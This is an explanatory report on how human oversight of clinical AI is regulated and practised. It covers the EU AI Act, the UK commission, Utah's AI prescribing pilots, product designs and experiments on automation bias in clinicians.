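Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to staff who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as euaiact.com explains in *EU AI Act human oversight*. The hospital may decide how to organise its staff for this purpose.

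Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per clinician. Suppose the provider tested its software with clinicians who spent five minutes on each nodule, but a hospital gives its own clinicians one minute. The provider may have done everything Article 14 requires. Whether the hospital has broken the law would depend on whether "support" includes enough time to do the job, which the Act does not specify.

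*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises this division of duties. The Act makes the provider responsible for helping overseers stay aware of automation bias. The analysis argues that the bias also comes from the system's design and the work setting, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address these causes. It adds that a duty to enable awareness is difficult to enforce.

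A clinician who knows all about automation bias can still miss an error late in a long shift, so safety engineers would first try to change the task, for instance by having the clinician record a judgement before seeing the software's answer. Article 14 allows a provider to design the system this way but does not require it.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their face or another physical feature. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

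The word "separately" matters because a second checker who knows the first one's answer adds much less protection. The Act does not require two checkers for any medical use, although many European breast screening programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram as a matter of screening policy.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties binds providers or hospitals yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as National Law Review reported.

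The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, including AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency or decides who is eligible for public health services. The later date applies to AI in medical devices and other products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws. The thyroid software would therefore have to meet Article 14 from August 2028.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act, where the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. Article 14 would then apply to medical AI only if the Commission wrote similar requirements into device law.

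In the meantime, hospitals must follow the GDPR, and manufacturers must follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The regulation ranks risk controls in the same order as ISO 14971, and a clinician's check usually comes last.

### A standard for oversight

Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The engineers and company representatives on standards committees may therefore decide much of what "effectively overseen" means in practice.

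*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the software has an override button, that the manual explains automation bias and that staff attended a course. But a hospital could pass every item while its clinicians missed most of the software's mistakes.

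A more informative test would be to plant known errors among ordinary cases and count how many the clinicians catch. It would cost much more, and the result might not hold in a busier hospital or after a software update. It would also need a pass mark, and Article 14 gives no basis for deciding whether clinicians who caught, say, 70 of 100 planted errors had overseen the system effectively. The pass mark should depend on how often the software is wrong and how much harm an error does, so a single figure for all high-risk AI would make little sense.

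The same paper lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among countries that already enforce similar but less specific requirements for human involvement.

### The UK's National Commission

Great Britain has no equivalent of Article 14. In September 2025 its medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an expert commission to advise on new rules. The MHRA published the result, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), on 10 September.

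Most people who gave evidence to the commission wanted a human to remain involved. In findings from its call for evidence, reproduced by the charity Patient Safety Learning, patients and the public expected a human clinician to check clinical decisions involving AI. Health professionals worried about over-reliance on the software. Industry supported "human-in-the-loop" safeguards, which is unsurprising because they can leave a clinician responsible for a product's mistakes.

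The commission's main proposals include staged authorisation. The government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares it to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would first use a new AI model under close supervision and tight limits. If the model proved safe and effective in practice, the MHRA could authorise it more fully. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the early stages could take place with health care providers that can show they are ready for AI.

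Under this approach, as in Utah's prescribing pilots, evidence can justify reducing human supervision. To decide whether to reduce it, the MHRA would need to know what the model produced before anyone corrected it, as well as what happened to the patients. Suppose a model makes 5 errors in every 100 cases and its supervisors correct 4 of them. Only 1 error reaches patients, so the model looks safe, but all 5 would reach them if the supervisors stopped checking.

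The World Health Organization (WHO) takes a similarly broad view of human control. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) says that humans should remain in control of health care systems and medical decisions. It proposes a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians evaluate AI during its development and use, with supervision at chosen points. This would not necessarily put a clinician in the loop for every output. In 2024 the WHO warned that automation bias could lead clinicians and patients to overlook errors made by large generative models.

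### Who carries the responsibility

The commission also recommended a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, health care providers, professionals and regulators would have distinct duties. When a hospital buys an AI product, the contract would set out which risk controls each side must provide. HTN quotes the commission's aim that frontline staff should not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support.

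For the thyroid software, the contract might require the developer to report any fall in accuracy and the hospital to give clinicians enough time to look at the images. If the hospital then cut that time, it could be held to its written commitment. An instruction to "use clinical judgement" contains no such commitment. The commission also wants patients to be able to obtain redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

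The commission recognised in its report that a clinician may become a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they did not design and could not fully check. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal claims, was disappointed with the commission's recommendations. A contract between a manufacturer and a hospital can divide costs between them, but it does not by itself stop a patient from suing the doctor or a professional regulator from investigating.

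ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, describes a related risk. A person can remain "nominally responsible" for a decision that the system has already settled in practice, which makes "human in the loop" a superficial form of governance. ai@cam suggests protecting human judgement with policies, evidence requirements and limits on what AI may do. England's health safety investigator welcomed a recommendation that bears on this. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*, it praised the attention to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, and supported the call for MHRA guidance to manufacturers.

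The commission found another gap in how software comes under regulation. HTN reports that many developers self-declare their AI as Class I, the lowest-risk group of devices. Some of these products may need more scrutiny before hospitals use them, and others are not devices at all. Recent MHRA guidance excludes from device regulation some software that only transcribes or summarises consultations, drafts letters or suggests codes "for a clinician to review". As with the US exemption, a product can fall outside device regulation partly because its developer expects a clinician to check it. The MHRA still advises users to consider what information and practices they need to use such products safely.

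MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations and sets out first steps for each. Until the government and regulators put them into effect, British hospitals must follow the existing device rules and a data protection law that requires human involvement to be "meaningful" but does not define the term.

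## What clinical AI products call human in the loop, 2022 to 2026

Laws on clinical AI mostly leave developers and hospitals to decide what human review involves. Some products require a doctor to read and sign every output, while others show a doctor only the cases that the software refers.

### Visit notes

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts a note for the medical record. The doctor then edits and signs the draft.

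In some early products, a second person checked the note in addition to the doctor. Nuance, which Microsoft later bought, launched its scribe DAX in 2020. Nuance's staff checked each draft before the doctor received it, which could take hours. In 2023 Nuance introduced a version that skipped this check and returned a draft within seconds. Both versions had a human in the loop, but in the newer one only the doctor checked the note.

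The British company Accurx combines prior review with retrospective review. Its vice-president of clinical, Satya Raghuvanshi, told Healthcare Management that clinicians sign off every note before it enters the record. The company also reviews a random sample each month and uses what it finds to change the product.

Doctors are well placed to check these notes because they attended the visit. If the draft mentions chest pain and the patient never did, the doctor may notice. An omission is harder to catch because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. A doctor who signs 20 notes in the evening will also remember less of each visit. Some AI scribes link each statement in the note to the matching part of the transcript, which makes a false statement quicker to check but doesn't show what is missing.

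*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution by Tyroch (2026), reproduces American Medical Association (AMA) policy that prohibits AI from creating records or messages for a physician without the physician's "consent and final review". The policy does not specify what the physician should compare the draft with.

### Replies to patients

Epic, whose record software many US hospitals use, began testing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in 2023. The clinician opens a message, sees a draft and chooses whether to start from it or from a blank reply. The patient receives a reply only when the clinician sends it.

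Clinicians have less to go on when reviewing a drafted message to a patient than when reviewing a visit note. If a draft says a potassium result was normal, the clinician can only tell whether that is true by checking the record. In simulations, doctors have sent some erroneous drafts unchanged. California's rule on AI messages lets a clinic omit the AI disclosure once a provider has read and reviewed the draft, so patients may not know to watch for such mistakes.

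Poursoltan and colleagues describe silent deployment, a way to test such software before anyone relies on it. The hospital stores the software's drafts without showing them to clinicians, then compares them with a reference standard. This measures the software's own errors. Once clinicians start editing the drafts, the messages patients receive reflect both the software and the editing.

### Reading lists and unread X-rays

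Some radiology software affects only how soon a human looks at a scan. Viz.ai's stroke software, which the FDA authorised in 2018, analyses scans of the brain's blood vessels and alerts a specialist if it detects a likely blockage. US rules do not let this type of software remove scans from the reading list, so a radiologist still reads every one.

The radiologist is therefore in the loop for the diagnosis, but nobody approves the order of the list. Suppose a scan with a blockage is third in line and each scan takes six minutes, so the radiologist will reach it in 12 minutes. If the software misses the blockage and moves four false alarms ahead of it, the wait becomes 36 minutes. Even a correct reading may then come too late to prevent some of the damage.

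The order of reading may also affect who gets the blame. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which people judged a malpractice case against a radiologist. About 75 per cent sided against the radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the flag.

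Other software reports some scans without a human reader. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal with high confidence and sends the rest to radiologists. Habli and colleagues call this arrangement decision referral. Oxipit proposes introducing ChestLink in stages, first on a hospital's past images, then with radiologists checking its reports, and finally without those checks.

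Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on the past X-rays of 1,529 Danish hospital patients in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023). The software correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal images and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, one of which showed a critical finding. In practice, 130 reports would have gone out without a radiologist reading them, about one in 13 of them wrong. That share would probably be lower in a healthier group, because most of these patients had abnormal images. The software identified 99 per cent of the abnormal images, while radiologists' original reports had identified only 72 per cent. A hospital that lets ChestLink report on its own has no human in the loop for the images the software clears, even if the hospital says that radiologists work alongside it.

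### Agents that prepare orders

Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which succeeded DAX in 2025, can also draft orders from what a doctor says during a visit. This is A2 on Liu and Liu's scale because the software prepares an action and a clinician confirms it. An error in an order can do harm sooner than one in a note, since a signed order may go straight to a pharmacy or laboratory.

The doctor can change or delete each proposed order, but again has to notice any missing order without being prompted. If an agent prepares five orders and the screen has one button to sign them all, the doctor may authorise all five after considering only the first.

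When an AI agent talks directly to patients, there is usually nobody there to approve each answer. Poursoltan and colleagues use the term "human on the loop" for arrangements such as routine outreach calls, in which staff review the conversations that the software escalates. By the definitions used here, the term fits only if staff watch closely enough to intervene. If the software fails to recognise that a patient is in danger, it may also fail to escalate the call, much as an alarm fails when it depends on the same broken sensor as the controls.

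The products compare as follows on the five questions from the thyroid example.

| Product | Which loop | What the human sees | What the human can change | Time | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | One visit's record | The draft, after attending the visit | Any part of the note | Between visits or after work | The note stays unsigned |
| Message drafts | One reply | The message and draft, and the record if opened | Any part of the reply | Often under a minute or two | The patient gets no reply |
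| Reading-list software | The order of the list | The flags, then each scan | The diagnosis, and sometimes the order | Normal reading time, but sooner or later | The scan waits |
| Reports on normal X-rays | All of a department's X-rays | Referred scans and any audit sample | How the department uses the software | None for the scans it clears | The report goes out |
| Draft orders | One patient's orders | A list of proposed orders | Each order | Usually part of the visit | The orders wait |

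### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary agreements that relax some state rules. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes the company's own proposal for renewing prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 eligible drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. A renewal works like this:

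1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that shares prescription records. If it finds one with a different dose, it refers the case to a physician.
3. The software asks about the drug's effect, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
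4. It either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or refers the patient to a physician.

The physician's role in step 4 shrinks over three stages. Pilots by Legion Health and Nolla Health follow a similar pattern. Legion's AI renews psychiatric medicines, and Nolla's issues new prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

| Stage | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health | The physician's place |
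|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients | In the loop |
| 2. Review of every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Out of the loop when the software prescribes |
| 3. Review of a sample after issue | 5 to 10 per cent, monthly | A random sample, monthly | A sample, weekly | Out of the loop, and most cases go unreviewed |

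The Nolla figures come from *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). Bruce says the second stage ends at the 500th patient overall, which would mean that stage covers 400 patients.

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said there were still "doctors in the loop" during the pilot's first stage, when the phrase was accurate. It would not be accurate for the second stage, which Poursoltan and colleagues would call "on the loop". A physician who reviews a prescription after it is issued can still help that patient, because people take these medicines for weeks. If the physician finds a mistake the next day, they can telephone the patient, who may have taken only one dose or may not have collected the medicine. Nolla's daily reviews in the second stage are more likely to catch a mistake this early than its weekly samples in the third.

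Patients can still ask for a physician, and a pharmacist still has to dispense the medicine. Doctronic's renewals are labeled for pharmacists as coming from an AI system, and pharmacists can refer any of them to a physician. If dispensing counts as part of the loop, a human is in it at every stage, but the pharmacist has not examined the patient or decided that treatment should continue.

Software makes more of the clinical decision in the acne pilot than in a prescription renewal, where a clinician has already chosen the drug for that patient. Nolla's software uses facial images and the patient's data to choose the initial treatment from those approved in advance. The pilot excludes severe acne and medicines taken by mouth. It runs until 5 October 2027.

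### What opens the next stage

Only Legion's published terms include a score. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the software to agree with physicians in more than 98 per cent of 250 requests in the first stage (at most four disagreements) and more than 99 per cent of 1,000 requests in the second (at most nine). Four disagreements in 250 is 1.6 per cent, but with so few cases the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 3.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

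Under its agreement, Doctronic will measure whether physicians agree with the software, what share of requests the software approves and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The agreement's section on case review sets no pass mark for any of these measures. ASCO AI in Oncology likewise describes Nolla's stages by numbers of patients. Those numbers show how much experience the company has, but a poor system would reach them too.

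In Doctronic's first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare. That agreement rate would fall well short of Legion's threshold. Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 renewals, and a physician would disagree with about 65 of them. In the first stage, the physician could stop all 65. If the rate stayed the same, all 65 would reach the pharmacy in the second stage, and the monthly sample in the third stage would include between three and seven of them.

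A disagreement can be harmless. In a status report about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that Doctronic had rated its disagreements as posing between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk". The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. Physicians also disagree with one another, and it is hard to say what a good agreement rate would be without knowing how often they do. Doctronic has since claimed 97 per cent agreement, and Nolla claims more than 96 per cent for its own system.

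More seriously, these scores come from the same reviews whose value is in doubt. A physician who approved everything unread would produce perfect agreement and move the software to the next stage. Doctronic's early results also came from the company's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. A better test would have some physicians decide before seeing the software's recommendation, or include planted errors.

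Sources also differ on how long Doctronic's first stage lasts. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients, but Medical Economics (2026) reports 250 decisions in each drug class. The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes, so under the per-class rule physicians would review at least 2,250 decisions in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data showing 2,317 requests between January and September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600.

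### Objections to the pilots

The state's medical licensing board (Utah Medical Board, 2026) objected in a letter that the state had not consulted it. It argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must refer complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always request one.

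The reply applies to cases that a person or the software recognises as difficult. It is less convincing for a patient who has forgotten to mention a new heart condition, because neither the patient nor the software would see a reason to refer the case. The pharmacist might notice a conflicting medicine, which provides a check that depends less on the patient's answers.

A physician who reviews the case may not notice either, if they rely on the history the software collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record from an in-person provider. This access would help the software and make the physician's review more independent of what the patient told the software. The memorandum compared this with the information clinicians normally have for renewals. The comparison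 is reasonable because Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient.

Utah has continued to expand the programme. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that three pilots approved in October could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. One is Nolla's, and the other two, which had not begun by early October, cover prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy.

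### Utah's draft definition of review

On 24 November 2026 Utah's AI office published draft legislation that would stop companies from describing the later stages of such pilots as meaningful review. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. The following would not count:

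- spot checks of some outputs
- checks made once the patient already has the output
- confirmation that the software ran or the paperwork is filled in, and nothing more
- arrangements in which doing nothing lets the output through
- review by someone whose workload, time or information does not allow them to assess each output properly

An agent that sends orders after ten minutes unless a doctor cancels them would fail the fourth condition. A system that requires a doctor to sign 200 drafts in an hour would probably fail the last condition, even if the doctor has full authority to change them.

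The draft calls a system "assistive" if it takes no clinical action without a provider's decision. Systems that act before review, or without meaningful review, could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. Whoever controls a system that acts before review could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider, so responsibility would shift towards the company as the clinician's role shrinks. The draft is meant for the 2027 legislative session and may change.

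### The arithmetic of attention

Utah's draft does not say how many outputs are too many. One way to find out is to compare the time a real check takes with the time the product is supposed to save:

time left per output = time without the software − (promised saving ÷ number of outputs)

Suppose a doctor spends 90 seconds on each of 40 patient messages a day, an hour in total. If a hospital buys drafting software that is supposed to save 40 minutes a day, or 60 seconds per message, the doctor would have 30 seconds left for each.

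A real check might take 15 seconds to read the patient's message, 20 to read the draft and 30 to confirm a result or dose in the record. At 65 seconds per message, checking would take about 43 minutes a day, so the software would save only 17 minutes. If half the messages didn't require a look at the record, it would save about 27 minutes. Saving the promised 40 minutes would leave the doctor about 30 seconds per message, which is too short to read both the message and the draft, even without checking the record.

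These figures are invented, but a hospital could replace them with its own. Record systems can log how long a draft stays open and whether the clinician opens the relevant result. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend combining editing patterns with data on review time, which would help explain why a doctor changes little in a draft.

The check can also feel pointless to the doctor. If one draft in 50 contains an error that only the record would reveal, the doctor will see about four such drafts in a five-day week. Opening the record for every draft takes 100 minutes a week, or 25 minutes per error. That may be well worth it if the errors are dangerous, but the doctor will find nothing wrong 49 times out of 50. Radiologists faced a similar problem with the false marks of early mammography software.

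The same arithmetic explains why companies want to leave the first stage in prescribing. At three minutes each, 250 renewals take 12.5 hours to review, which is easy for a pilot. A service handling 1,000 renewals a day would need 50 hours of physician time daily, or 2.5 to 5 hours if physicians checked only 5 to 10 per cent. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, which according to Medical Economics covers identity checks and record retrieval. Even if the whole fee went to the reviewer, 20 reviews an hour would bring in $80, less than an hour of a US physician's time usually costs. The company therefore has a financial reason to reduce review regardless of the evidence, which makes it more important to set a pass mark in advance.

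### Oversight after deployment

Hospitals may check a product carefully before they buy it but not afterwards. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises an unnamed review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after deployment.

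Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" once software goes live is stronger than the finding supports. Researchers often write up a project soon after launch and may leave out routine monitoring. Twelve studies are also weak evidence about hospitals in general, and Accurx says it does continuing checks through monthly audits. But if a hospital cites such a study as evidence that its AI has a human in the loop, the study may not show that anyone still checks whether the software's performance has declined.

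A larger survey by Paige Nong and colleagues, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), found that 65 per cent of the hospitals surveyed used predictive models. Of those, only 61 per cent had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data, and only 44 per cent had evaluated them for bias. The survey dates from 2023, before many hospitals had adopted generative AI.

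Monitoring is harder than repeating the original accuracy test. Poursoltan and colleagues explain that a useful warning can make a model look worse. If software correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate and staff prevent it, the prediction counts as wrong. A hospital that tracked only accuracy might abandon a system that was saving lives. To measure the combined effect of software and staff, the hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without the system, ideally by assigning its use at random.

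From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will stop requiring certified record systems to disclose how predictive tools were built and how they perform, according to Nonalgorithmic. US hospitals may then have less information about these tools. Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain this information before they deploy a tool. Hospitals would also have to record which version is running, when a clinician must review or overrule it, and who is told when it fails.

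## Experiments on clinicians checking AI, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have tested how well clinicians catch an AI system's mistakes by planting errors in its answers about heart sounds, mammograms and written cases, and in draft messages. Participants missed many errors and sometimes replaced correct outputs with wrong ones. Trials in working clinics have had better results, mostly when the human had a different task.

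### An AI that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice a reliable system going wrong. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system, which the instructions described as 96 per cent accurate, gave its own answer for each recording.

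The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that they were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of a different sound from the one playing, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half had to classify the sound first, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make people think before they accept a suggestion.

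On the first ten recordings, participants scored 81 per cent on average. They would have scored 90 per cent by accepting every answer. On the last ten, they scored 58 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two ways to define successful oversight: the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the human alone. Participants did no better than the AI on the first ten recordings. They beat it on the other 30, but did worse than people who had not yet seen its answers.

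On the last ten recordings, participants who classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the answer first. With only ten recordings, this reversal is weak evidence that committing to a view first does harm, but it gives no support to the idea that doing so is enough to protect people from a faulty system.

The participants' initial classifications did not get worse during the experiment, but their confidence in them fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the software. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

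### Errors in messages and diagnoses

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area answered 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The doctors missed two thirds of the errors on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. Even so, 90 per cent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

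Many doctors edited a faulty draft without fixing the error. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not correct the error. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, which is seven to nine doctors per draft. So at least four doctors per draft changed something but left the error in place. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of careful review would have been wrong about these doctors.

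*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that, in a live setting, 75 health professionals in a New York health system used 19.4 per cent of their AI-drafted replies to patients. Leaving the rest unused keeps some bad drafts away from patients, but we still don't know how many errors clinicians miss in the drafts they do use.

Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Twenty-two doctors received error-free recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had inserted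 errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Participants could choose whether to use the chatbot, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
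| Correct diagnosis named first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These are averages over all six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors did not affect the doctors' scores on the other three cases, the doctors lost about 28 points of reasoning score on each case with an error.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the outline of a talk on this line of research, says that AI can improve doctors' diagnoses but that doctors remain vulnerable when it is wrong.

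In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three cases. As a warning, half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The doctors who saw the warning scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

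The experiment cannot separate the effect of the general figure from that of the traffic light. But the light works like a plant operator's alarm, signalling that a particular output needs attention. It comes from three other models, so how well it directs the doctor's review depends on their accuracy.

### One thousand mammograms

To work out how review affects a whole caseload, we need to know how often clinicians correct the AI when it is wrong and how often they overrule it when it is right. Few experiments report both rates, but a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes that study as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

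In that study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
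|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose a hospital's software grades 950 out of 1,000 mammograms correctly and 50 wrongly. If very experienced radiologists reviewed them all at the rates in the table, they would correct 50 × 0.455, or about 23, of the errors. They would also change 950 × (1 − 0.823), or about 168, of the correct grades to wrong ones.

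| Out of 1,000 cases | Very experienced | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 23 | 10 |
| AI errors passed | 27 | 40 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 168 | 193 |
| Wrong grades after review | 195 | 233 |
| Wrong grades without review | 50 | 50 |

The heart-sound trial suggests that such a high rate of wrong overrides also occurs outside mammography. When the AI was right nine times in ten, participants scored 81 per cent. They must therefore have rejected between 10 per cent of its correct answers, if they caught none of its mistakes, and 21 per cent, if they caught them all.

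Review reduces the number of errors only if:

AI error rate × share of errors corrected > AI accuracy × share of correct outputs overridden

Radiologists can improve a poor AI system and make a good one worse without changing how they work. In Dratsch's study, they corrected 45.5 per cent of the software's errors and overrode 17.7 per cent of its correct outputs. In the study's last 40 mammograms, 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong. Correcting and overriding at these rates would then raise accuracy slightly, from 70 to 71 per cent. If the software were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, the same rates would lower accuracy. Radiologists would have to override no more than 2.4 per cent of correct outputs to avoid this.

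An error count weights every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. Some differences in BI-RADS grade make no difference to the patient, and a hospital might reasonably accept several unnecessary recalls to avoid one missed cancer. Whether the 23 corrections outweigh the 168 wrong overrides depends on how many of the 168 sent healthy women for tests and how many dismissed a cancer that the software had found.

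Review is more worthwhile for drafted messages, because a doctor who rewords an accurate message usually leaves it accurate. If 50 of 1,000 drafts were wrong and doctors missed two thirds of the errors, as in the simulation, they would catch about 17 and send the other 33. Patients would be better off than if nobody checked, but about one message in 30 would still contain an error.

### Why the reviewer is not an independent check

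If the radiologists' mistakes had been independent of the software's, the radiologists would have been equally accurate whether its suggestion was right or wrong. Very experienced radiologists misgraded 17.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right. At that rate they would have let through 9 of the 50 errors in the example, not 27. The same calculation for inexperienced radiologists gives 10, not 40. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so harder images are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

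Safety engineers would call this high dependence, so multiplying the two error rates would greatly underestimate how many mistakes reach patients.

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have doctors make their own judgement before they see the AI's. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher named Xu describes an experiment in which doctors who saw an AI recommendation first deferred to it more, especially when a language model explained it. That result favours asking the doctor first. But the heart-sound trial found no benefit from doing so, and in the Danish thyroid trial most changes clinicians made after seeing the software's answer were for the worse.

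Both results make sense if we distinguish the first judgement from the final one. A doctor who has not seen the AI's answer can give an independent first judgement. If the same doctor then sees the answer and defers to it, the final decision is no longer independent, and a useful disagreement is lost. A hospital could instead keep both answers and send cases where they differ to someone else. Breast screening programmes already do something like this when two radiologists disagree. It takes more staff time, and that person needs to be able to tell which answer is right.

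### Better results in screening and primary care

Sweden's MASAI trial used software to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual one, in which two radiologists read every scan. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk scans, marks on suspicious areas.

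Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI software and 5.0 without it. False alarm rates were similar, at 1.5 and 1.4 per cent, and the software cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

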